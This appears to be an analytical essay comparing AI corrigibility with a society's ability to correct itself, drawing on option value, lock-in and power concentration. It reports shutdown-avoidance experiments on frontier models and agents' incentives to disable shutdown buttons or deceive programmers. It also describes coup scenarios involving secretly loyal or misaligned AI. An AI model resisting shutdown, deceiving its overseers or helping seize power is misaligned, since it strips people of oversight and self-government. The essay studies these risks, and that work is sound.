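
AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. A society is correctable in a similar sense if the people in it can still change its course. The comparison is useful because institutions can resist correction much as an AI system might, but it is limited because nobody can stand outside a society and shut it down.

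### What makes an AI system corrigible

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to AI safety research. A corrigible system, as the paper defines it, meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, so any new agent it builds must be corrigible too.

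Most fixed goals give an agent a reason to violate these conditions. Suppose programmers build an agent to maximise some quantity *U* and later realise that they should have chosen something else. Even if the agent understands what they meant, it has a reason to stop them from changing its goal, because it values only *U* and the change would result in less of it.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when the programmers press a button, but a reward of the wrong size creates bad incentives. Suppose the agent gets 10 for finishing its task, there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button first, and disabling the button reduces its reward by 1. If the agent gets nothing for shutting down, it expects 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. If it gets 20 for shutting down, its best option is to make the programmers press the button,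 perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward close to 10 removes both incentives, but it leaves the agent indifferent to the button, with no reason to repair it if it breaks. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this reasoning proves less than people suppose. An agent may have several goals, and respect for what people want could outweigh the goals that shutdown would frustrate. He also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind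 later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour, though the experiment involved no serious harm and is weak evidence about more dangerous situations.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) offers a more recent definition, proposing an AI whose overriding objective is to empower a designated person, its principal, to guide, correct and control it. The AI would point out its own flaws unprompted and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. In one of the paper's training examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms label this response a failure because the AI is serving a purpose other than its principal's power to correct it.

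*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to legitimate principals, from submissive agents, which follow any instruction, even a malicious one. This distinction is very important when the principal is a government.

### How far the comparison holds

| | AI system | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Who corrects | Programmers or other authorised people | Voters, judges, journalists and strikers, who are all members of it |
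| What they correct | One agent's goals or behaviour | Laws, rulers, technologies and habits |
| Channel | Shutdown or retraining | Elections, courts, legislation and protest |
| What resists | The agent's reason to keep its present goals | People who gain from the present course, and the cost of changing many things together |

The four conditions are reasonable when applied to a government. It should leave office when it loses an election, and it should not deceive voters in order to stay. It should repair courts and electoral rolls even when they could be used against it. It should not hand its powers to a body that voters cannot hold accountable.

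A president who expects to go to prison after losing office also has an incentive to resist removal, much like the agent that earns nothing for shutting down. Negotiators sometimes offer dictators immunity or comfortable exile for this reason. Companies resist correction as well. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

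Constitutions set courts and parliaments against politicians who want to keep power. This works tolerably well, partly because politicians are not much cleverer than judges. Soares and colleagues advise against countering an AI's incentives in this way. They doubt that penalties for deception would make an agent safe, since a clever agent would look for a kind of deception that the penalty did not cover. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

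According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. It might do so because it valued them, or because its design made them impossible to evade. A system that simply lacked the ability to evade them would not be the superintelligence in question. Governments have mostly lacked that ability, because they need soldiers and officials who might refuse to help them. If AI replaced those people, a state's correctability would depend much more on whether its rulers wanted to accept correction.

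Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, reverses the comparison by proposing to build institutions inside an AI system. Its modules would compete for computing resources under rules that made good behaviour the most advantageous strategy for each. Chai accepts that no institution eliminates self-interest, and hopes only to make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, which is roughly what a good constitution achieves. However, human designers would still choose the number of modules and their functions, because Chai thinks the system cannot do this itself. A society has no outside designer, so its members have to change its constitution while living under it.

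### Correcting a society from inside

Programmers who correct an AI system have one agent to change. But in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, the problem comes from many firms, and correcting one firm's AI would not stop the others, even if every firm disliked the result. A society's course can therefore be hard to change without anyone defending it.

Citizens who want to correct their society also depend on it for their income, their safety and most of their information. Großmann describes a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018) that illustrates how that information can mislead. Software sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime because more of them are there, and the new records lead the software to send still more. This can happen even if the police accurately record the crime wherever they go. A police chief who checked the software against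 those records could easily conclude that it was working.

Being part of the society that needs correcting also has advantages. Residents of the area may know that the records are misleading, and officers can refuse to go on. Programmers cannot stop a machine by refusing to work if it runs without them.

The hardest difference to deal with is that a society shapes what its members want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Großmann adds that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act for themselves.

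Soares and colleagues can require that an AI not manipulate its programmers, but no society could avoid influencing what its members want, since parents and schools do so every day. If people approved of rule by AI because they had grown up with it, it would be hard to know how much weight to give their approval. A more practical test is whether people who dislike the present course can still argue against it, persuade others and get it changed.

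### Popper on removing rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper based his theory of democracy on the question of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In a 1988 article that The Economist later reprinted as *From the archives*, he complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had instead asked who should rule. He thought a vote to dismiss the government was the best method yet invented for limiting the harm a bad ruler can do, though he did not claim that majorities are usually right.

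Popper's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), first published in Der Spiegel, divides states into those whose people can remove the government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot. It also gives a reason to expect better government from the first kind, since rulers who can lose office have a strong incentive to keep people content. On this view, rule by even a very wise AI would be acceptable only if people could dismiss it. Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator would take away everyone else's responsibility.

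Elections alone do not make a society correctable. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in the blog post *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), Popper notes that a majority could make everyone over six feet tall pay all the taxes. He therefore required rulers to have limited powers and to safeguard the institutions through which a minority can work for change. The second requirement closely resembles the demand that a corrigible AI protect its own shutdown button.

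Project Syndicate's *democracy without democrats* raises the problem that voters may replace a government that believes in democracy with one that does not. Popper's answer was that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss governments. For the same reason, he would say that a society has no right to vote, even after a fair debate, to hand its major decisions to AI permanently. But this fixes one rule permanently to keep all the others open to change, and someone who valued self-government for its own sake could object to that.

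The test has a larger gap because it concerns rulers, and gradual disempowerment can happen without a bad one. A country could change its government every four years while ministers of every party relied on the same AI systems to write and carry out policy. Popper noticed a milder form of this problem. He admitted that bureaucrats are very hard to hold to account, and he disliked coalition governments because voters cannot pass judgement when several parties share responsibility. Responsibility would be even harder to assign if a minister, a software company and thousands of AI agents shared it.

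### Collingridge on decisions that are easy to correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar influenced by Popper, applied similar reasoning to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He applied the word "corrigible" to decisions long before AI researchers applied it to machines. He started from what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908 governments could easily have altered the design and use of the car, but nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality and city life.

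Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes him as calling a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can undo quickly at small expense. He considered choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open equivalent to this advice.

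*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, distinguishes two of Collingridge's terms. Corrigibility is how easily people can correct particular errors, while controllability is how well, how cheaply and how soon they can redirect a technology as a whole. The control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy, rises as the technology becomes entrenched and other things come to depend on it. Collingridge also blamed competition, which leads rivals to perfect one option instead of exploring others, and dogmatism among experts who favour an existing technology. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have all of these, although their operators can replace the software running in them fairly quickly.

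His ideas fit gradual disempowerment better than Popper's, because a society can become hard to correct through entrenchment without anyone seizing power. They also suggest practical precautions, such as keeping some trained staff in a tax office that has switched to AI.

Croy objects that such precautions cost money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend. Suppose keeping some of the tax office's staff costs 20 million over ten years. If the AI system turns out to be a mistake, rebuilding the office will cost 60 million without those people and 10 million with them. Keeping them saves money on average only if the chance of a mistake is above 40 percent. If rebuilding without them would cost 510 million, the chance only has to be above 4 percent. Collingridge denied that people could make such estimates early in a technology's life, which is when he wanted them to decide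 on precautions.

Croy concludes that people need some ability to predict, and that they should include some corrigible options among the technologies they develop instead of insisting that every technology be corrigible. This seems right for most technologies, but it is less reassuring if firms and governments all adopt the same option, because then nobody maintains the alternatives.

Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto. A veto before adoption keeps options open, but a group that profits from the technology could later veto its withdrawal.

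### Whether corrigible AI systems would be enough

If every AI system were corrigible, society might become easier to correct too. Potham and Harms expect such systems to amplify human judgement, so people's control would grow with AI capabilities. If a manager told their AI to maximise profits, it would ask about the time frame, the acceptable methods and whether to flag harm to others. Millions of such assistants could help people notice where society was heading, compare alternatives and draft the laws or agreements needed to change course.

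However, people can notice a problem and still not correct it. The firms in the layoff model foresee the result, and Mark, the owner of the social network in Korinek and Balwit's example, knew about the polarisation and carried on. A corrigible assistant would warn him and then do as he asked. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think a whole society could keep drifting while each AI did its job. Potham and Harms leave systems that answer to several people for later research. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the developer, the company, the operator and the user may all have claims on one agent, and that deciding who takes precedence is not a purely technical matter.

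Corrigible AI could make a society harder to correct. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. All ten will comply only about 11 percent of the time. If ten copies of one AI model do the work instead and always decide alike, the same 20 percent chance of refusal means the order is carried out 80 percent of the time. If the model defers unconditionally to whoever gives the order, the order is always carried out.

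Officials can obstruct lawful orders, including those of a new government that voters elected to change course. An obedient AI civil service would remove this obstacle, so elections could have more effect, but it would also make it easier for the winner to cancel the next election.

Much therefore depends on whom the AI systems obey and whether people can remove that person. Potham and Harms want certified principals, independent audits and technical limits that no command can override. Such a limit might stop an AI from helping to cancel an election, but its principal could not correct the AI on that point, and somebody would have to choose the limits. Requiring AI systems to defer to legitimate authority raises a similar difficulty, because after a disputed election both sides would claim to be the legitimate government and the systems would have to obey one of them.

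## Whether irreversibility justifies a control-based definition

People can correct most mistakes while someone still has the power to do so. This suggests defending the control-based definition on the grounds that losing the ability to steer society differs from other failures because it makes them permanent. The defence relies on an idea economists worked out in the 1970s for the much smaller problem of whether to develop wild land.

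### What it is worth to wait

Suppose a society is deciding whether to hand its major decisions to an AI system permanently. Suppose also that the handover has a 0.7 probability of going well, which is worth 100, and a 0.3 probability of going badly, which is worth −100, while carrying on as before is worth 0. If the society has to choose today, handing over is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, so it should hand over. If it can wait until it knows how the handover would go, it will hand over only in the good case, which is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 on average. Being able to wait is therefore worth 30, minus any losses from the delay.

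Economists call this 30 the option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced the idea in the same year. (This is the same Arrow who proved the theorem about social rankings.) Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the model. Someone decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land. Nobody can undo the development, and nobody knows its later benefits until the second period begins. If B(1) is the later benefit of developed land and B(0) that of undeveloped land, the option value of leaving the land alone at first is

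E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the best average result of choosing beforehand. In the handover example, they are 70 and 40, a difference of 30. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice she would have made before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which would leave out the difference of 30 in the example.

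The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If the society could easily undo a bad handover, it could hand over today and still get close to 70, so the benefit comes from being able to go back, not from the delay itself. Waiting would be worthless if it taught the society nothing, and partial learning makes waiting worth something in between. Suppose the society tests the AI system and follows the result. A test that is right 90 percent of the time gives an average of 60, while one that is right 70 percent of the time gives 40, the same as handing over without a test.

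There are few estimates of how large option value is in practice. The OECD reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified clearing less tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn for another year at more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements. We can infer little about AI from either study, but the Costa Rican result suggests that how good or bad a handover is likely to be could matter more than the value of keeping the option open.

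### From wild land to human values

Bostrom applied this reasoning to humanity's aims in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues that if people are profoundly unsure what they should ultimately want, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a strategy in *The Precipice* (2020). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and then enter the long reflection that MacAskill also wants. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is only one way to lose humanity's potential. Civilisation could also collapse beyond recovery, or people could live for ever in a "world in chains" under totalitarian rule.

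In an interview with Rob Wiblin reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill gives a moral reason for keeping options open. He thinks people today are probably making deep moral mistakes that later generations will regard as a travesty, so he puts a lot of weight on "moral option value" and on learning more about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog starts from almost the same premise but doubts that people can be trusted to learn, and concludes that they should let more virtuous AI systems decide.

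These philosophers were not defining structural misalignment, but their reasoning can support the control-based definition. A society may be poor, unjust or cruel to animals before its members agree that anything is wrong, but as long as they can steer, they may recognize the problem and fix it. Even someone who does not know which outcomes are bad can therefore see that a permanent loss of steering would make any bad outcome permanent. If a mistake does 10 units of harm in each generation, the total is 20 if people correct it after two generations and 500 if it goes uncorrected for fifty.

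A permanent loss of steering makes good outcomes permanent as well as bad ones. If a steerable society abandons a good arrangement by mistake, every later generation loses the benefit. So irreversibility alone is no reason to prefer a steerable society. The argument also requires that people be more likely to give up bad arrangements than good ones. The option-value argument already includes this assumption, because its premise is that people will choose correctly once they know the facts.

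### How a short hold on power could last

Until now, nobody has been able to control the distant future. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or inventions disrupt their plans. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this could change within the lifetimes of people alive today. He guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

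One of these causes is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A dominant power could train an AGI to uphold the constitution, give it control over police and military robots, and store copies in many places. If later versions changed, officials could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. Rulers could also live indefinitely, or design new generations who would never want to rebel. A dictatorship with such citizens would hardly need surveillance, because they would sincerely support it.

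A ruler could gain permanent power without being able to hold it indefinitely at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and gives the example of a world government whose leaders can very probably keep power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. If their chance of losing power were 10 percent in every period, they would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods and would eventually fall. But if that chance halved each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

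This matters for the control-based definition because the point of no return could come well before anything looked permanent. After eight years, people might still have courts, newspapers and a realistic hope of removing the government, but most of their chances to do so would already have passed. MacAskill thinks the process could also start without a tyrant. He suggests that if the United States were the first to develop superintelligence and then built AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, its founders might turn out to have shaped the very long-term future.

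A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, doubts that the future would stabilise, because several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, and natural selection would continue among them. MacAskill's partial answer is that one power might dominate the rest, or that defence might become much easier than attack, especially between distant star systems. Both are possible, but the technology to enforce a constitution within one country would not guarantee either.

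MacAskill also avoids defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave, because in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

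Lock-in in this sense differs from lost steering capacity. If every citizen had an unshakeable love of the constitution, they could still vote to change it, but its future would be settled. But if AI-run businesses and armies competed without any human influence, people would have lost steering capacity even though nobody could predict where society would end up. Irreversibility is a reason to worry about the first society, but perhaps less of a reason to worry about the second, unless people could never regain their influence.

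### Keeping good futures within reach

MacAskill proposes viatopia, the good intermediate state mentioned earlier. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with what Popper called piecemeal engineering, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks most past utopias look dreadful now, but he doubts that people can use a piecemeal approach to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for better decisions.

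His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, and debate in which better arguments win over time. It also includes two aims that are in tension: keeping a wide range of futures possible, and making viatopian structures stable enough that people cannot easily overturn them. Keeping most options open therefore means closing a few, which is the lock-in paradox again, and somebody has to decide which to close before people have worked out what they value.

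In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests doing this in small steps, each of which could lead to the next. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month, and by the end of it, its leaders might see that they needed another. A global convention could write a constitution that its members would renegotiate after a year. At each step, people would decide with more information and better AI advice than they have now.

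One commenter points out that a dictator who wants power will want it again next year, but people who pause to think may change their minds about continuing the pause. The commenter also notes that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could gradually become lock-in. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a provisional government needs more time or never intends to leave.

### When the option does harm

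An extra option never hurts an ideal chooser, because she can ignore it. But a real public might take an option it should ignore, like the bad judges in the earlier example, or like a society that relied on a test of the AI system that was right less than 70 percent of the time.

The online essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises a related argument, that people should prevent human extinction because they can always end civilisation later if it turns out badly. The essay argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to end it, because if they had both, the future would be unlikely to be so terrible. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents.

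A control theorist can accept this, since she wants people to keep their ability to steer and not merely to survive. She has more trouble answering a commenter on the essay who fears that even thoughtful people in full control might choose a terrible future, for instance out of a desire for harsh retribution or a willingness to persecute outsiders. The commenter thinks the argument from option value works best when one person keeps her own options open, because humanity is a different agent and may use the options in ways that person would hate.

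Delay can also be dangerous. Suppose that while the society waits, there is some chance of a disaster as bad as a failed handover, such as a rival state attacking with more advanced AI. Waiting is better than handing over immediately only if that chance is below about 18 percent, because each percentage point of risk lowers the average result of waiting by 1.7 from 70. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Waiting for better science might save governments money they could not recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of the damage is also irreversible.

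The simple model also treats the decision as all or nothing, but a society can hand over some decisions and keep others. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, found that some of its conclusions change when the amount of development can vary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back under uncertainty applies more widely than economists generally recognise. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. If AI could end extreme poverty, for example, many poor people would have good reason not to wait.

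### Powers and commitments that close options

People sometimes need more joint power to avoid a disaster, but that power can cause lock-in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines that terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone, and that forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. The government would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable forever. If survival without the government is worth 100, refusing it gives 99 on average and accepting it gives 95. Refusing is therefore better, but accepting would be better if the risk of extinction were 10 percent.

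A world government of this kind would increase humanity's capacity to act together, so it could count as a gain in steering capacity, at least at first. Hanson's objection to institutions that restrain competition also applies, since a body strong enough to prevent one kind of lock-in could impose another. Ord notes that an option can be harmful if using it would close off many others, and that deliberately causing human extinction is such an option. He thinks it would probably be better to make these options slow to use, or to require a large supermajority for them, than to lock in a rule against lock-in, because people might later have a good reason to use them.

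Constitutional rights work in a similar way. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Some entrenched rights directly protect option value. A rule that no majority may cancel elections removes one option and protects many others, which is why Popper could defend it. A permanent ban on slavery also removes an option, but people support it mainly because slavery is wrong, not to keep other options open. Most would not want a later generation to be able to reconsider it.

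In 1789 Thomas Jefferson asked James Madison whether one generation has a right to bind another, and suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the milder proposal that major treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings should need explicit reauthorisation. Requiring reauthorisation makes sense for rules about new and poorly understood matters, but it would be a bad way to protect a minority, because the minority's rights could lapse just when the majority had turned against it.

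MacAskill also points out that refusing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless, since fascists might take over later. A fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. This makes attempts at lock-in more likely, and means that a sincere belief that a commitment is good is weak evidence that it should be permanent. A permanent ban on slavery has better support, because it protects people who would otherwise lose nearly all control over their own lives and because people with very different values now accept it.

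### A reason to protect steering, or a definition

In these arguments, the power to steer is valuable because of what it leads to. The 30 in the handover example is a difference between two average results, so an outcome theorist can accept the calculation and protect steering capacity for its results. *Beyond Existential Risk* itself concludes that people should "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur", which implies that some lock-ins could be good.

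The two definitions still disagree about a society that gambles and gets lucky. Suppose the society in the example permanently hands over control without waiting, and the handover goes well. It gets 100, the best possible result. The option-value argument implies that the gamble was needless, but it gives no reason to object to the society that resulted. Under the control-based definition, that society is still misaligned.

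She could reply that nobody would know the gamble had succeeded, since moral competence is so hard to test. People may learn in a few centuries that what looked like success was a grave mistake. This is a good reply, and it gives people a lasting reason to keep some way to reverse the handover. But on this view, losing the ability to steer is a warning that bad results may follow and go uncorrected, and that warning may be false. The reason also weakens as the arrangement becomes more trustworthy, as in the example with the judges. If the handover had a 99 percent chance of going well, waiting for certainty would add only 1 on average, so even a small loss from delay could outweigh that gain.

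Irreversibility therefore supports a strong presumption against permanently giving up steering capacity, especially while people know little about AI systems or their own values. Anyone who proposes a permanent handover should have to show why it cannot be made reversible or postponed. To call the lucky society misaligned, a control theorist must also assume that it is bad for people to lose the power to govern themselves even when they would never have used it to improve anything.

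## Whose power to steer counts

The control-based definition doesn't specify who has to lose the ability to steer society. Suppose a hundred people, all citizens of two countries, direct the AI systems that run the world's economy, armies and government offices, and the systems obey them faithfully. If the hundred dislike where society is heading, they can change its direction. Everyone else has food and housing, but their votes have no effect and they have no work to withhold.

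Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who has it and at what level, and note that a government can sometimes strengthen its own control at its people's expense. In their terms, the hundred have control of society and the other eight billion have lost it. This is an accurate description of the case, but it leaves open whether humanity has lost control.

### Four readings of "human control"

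"Human control" could mean that some humans steer, that a majority of people could change course if they wanted to, that every person has a share in steering, or that every state does. Two more invented worlds help tell these readings apart. In one, every country is a democracy in which the same 60 percent of voters win every vote, and governments settle world affairs by treaty. In the other, each of the 193 members of the United Nations has a dictator whom nobody can remove, and the dictators vote as equals in a world council.

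| Are humans in control if... | A hundred rulers | Democracies with a permanent minority | A council of dictators |
|---|---|---|---|
| some humans steer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a majority could change course? | No | Yes | No |
| every person has a share? | No | Only if a vote that never wins is a share | No |
| every state has a share? | No | Yes | Yes |

If it is enough that some humans steer, none of the three worlds counts as misaligned. This reading covers only the danger that AI systems or competition run society with no human in charge. That danger matches what Bales calls disenfranchisement, which does not happen under a human dictator.

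A council of dictators, one from each state, would have only 93 more rulers than a group of a hundred people, though giving every state a share of power sounds much fairer. Chin and colleagues suggest that the United Nations can be said to have acted on humanity's behalf when it set the Sustainable Development Goals. That is reasonable for goals such as ending hunger, which few citizens oppose, but less so where governments and citizens want different things, as they might over surveillance.

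A state's share of power can also shrink without anyone taking it away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares two economies on the same growth path, A and B, with A slightly ahead. At time *t*, B's size is e^(*t*ⁿ) and A's is e^((*t* + *c*)ⁿ), where *c* is A's head start. If *n* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of A's size to B's never changes. If *n* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises over time, and so does the ratio. With *n* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, A is 1.3 times as large as B at time 0, 3.5 times at time 1 and 26 times at time 3. Country B would keep its seat in any world council, but country A would have less reason to listen to it as the gap grew. Nobody knows whether AI will make economies grow like this.

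### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed

Governments already talk about human control of AI without specifying which humans they mean. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The wording was not new. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) described China's account of the leaders' talks in September, in which Xi said they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Because people misuse AI, preventing misuse requires more than keeping AI in human hands.

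US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China agree that a person must take part in the decision before either starts a major military operation, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement much more broadly, as covering any military decision that AI makes. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The leaders also differed on regulation, which Trump warned could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

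The hundred rulers could sign both statements and keep to them, and so could a single general who personally ordered every attack by an army of robots. Such an agreement is meant to stop machines from starting a war by themselves, which a president and a politburo can both promise, so this is not a fault in it. But it gives little protection to people who have no say over the human who gives the order, including the roughly four fifths of the world's people who live in neither country.

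### Rule by a few people or by none

Rule by a hundred people is an extreme case, but some researchers think something like it is one of the more likely ways for AI to go wrong. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), co-written by Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts, and robots that could do physical work, would together remove this dependence. The report describes three ways a small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

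- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. In one scenario, a government facing a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to her. That generation would do the same to the one after it, until some of the systems were running an army.
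- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use them to design weapons or hack into military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest stayed out of it.

Aligning AI with its operators does not remove the danger that someone will use it to seize power, because a person plotting to do so would want an AI that faithfully serves them. A plotter whose AI was secretly misaligned might also succeed, but only until the AI took power for itself.

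In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson compares such outcomes with one in which nobody is left in charge. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans in a world that has solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of his reasons is that only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. Like Greenblatt, he expects truthful AI advisers to warn them in time. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation would help keep them to their agreements. At worst, he thinks, they could sit out the competition in a bunker and later take control of whatever their AI delegates had won.

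The tenfold figure is a guess by someone who works on coups, and no calculation supports it. It also assumes that those dozens of people would really be in charge, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. People can keep formal power after losing real control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. But this loss of power was not imperceptible, since much of it happened through a civil war and a revolution.

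Davidson also makes the strongest case he can that everyone could be disempowered. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting the systems for sale. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger, and the people who object control a shrinking part of the economy. Coordination is much harder in this world because so many people make the decisions. Spreading power widely makes rule by a hundred people less likely, but it can make a drift that nobody wants harder to stop. Forethought still recommends spreading some power. It wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers and no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

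Gradual disempowerment, like a coup, could leave a few people in charge if the owners of capital and the heads of states and AI companies keep their power. So Davidson's comparison is between a world that a few people steer and a world that no human steers, and gradual disempowerment could lead to either.

A survey of experts supports taking concentration of power seriously, but not his ranking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave five risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome even if society took practical precautions. These included the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment, which is closer to the gradual process. The survey counted both a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars and the global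 collapse of democracy as catastrophic, so its figures are little help in estimating the probability of anything like the hundred rulers.

These estimates matter for the choice of definition. Suppose extreme concentration has a 10 percent chance and, following Davidson's ratio, the disempowerment of everyone under aligned AI has a 1 percent chance. If rule by any human counts as human control, the control-based definition covers only the less likely outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the result of concentration as the political disempowerment of almost all humans, who would have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. It would make little difference to them whether a hundred people or nobody still had a say.

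Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who thinks it does has to explain why the means of correcting it would fail. If the other eight billion people could vote the hundred out, humanity could still steer society. In the test case the eight billion cannot do this, because the AI systems obey only the hundred and need nobody else's help.

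### Who is entitled to a share

If rule by a few is not enough, someone has to say who else counts. A vote cannot settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A common answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of it in 1970.

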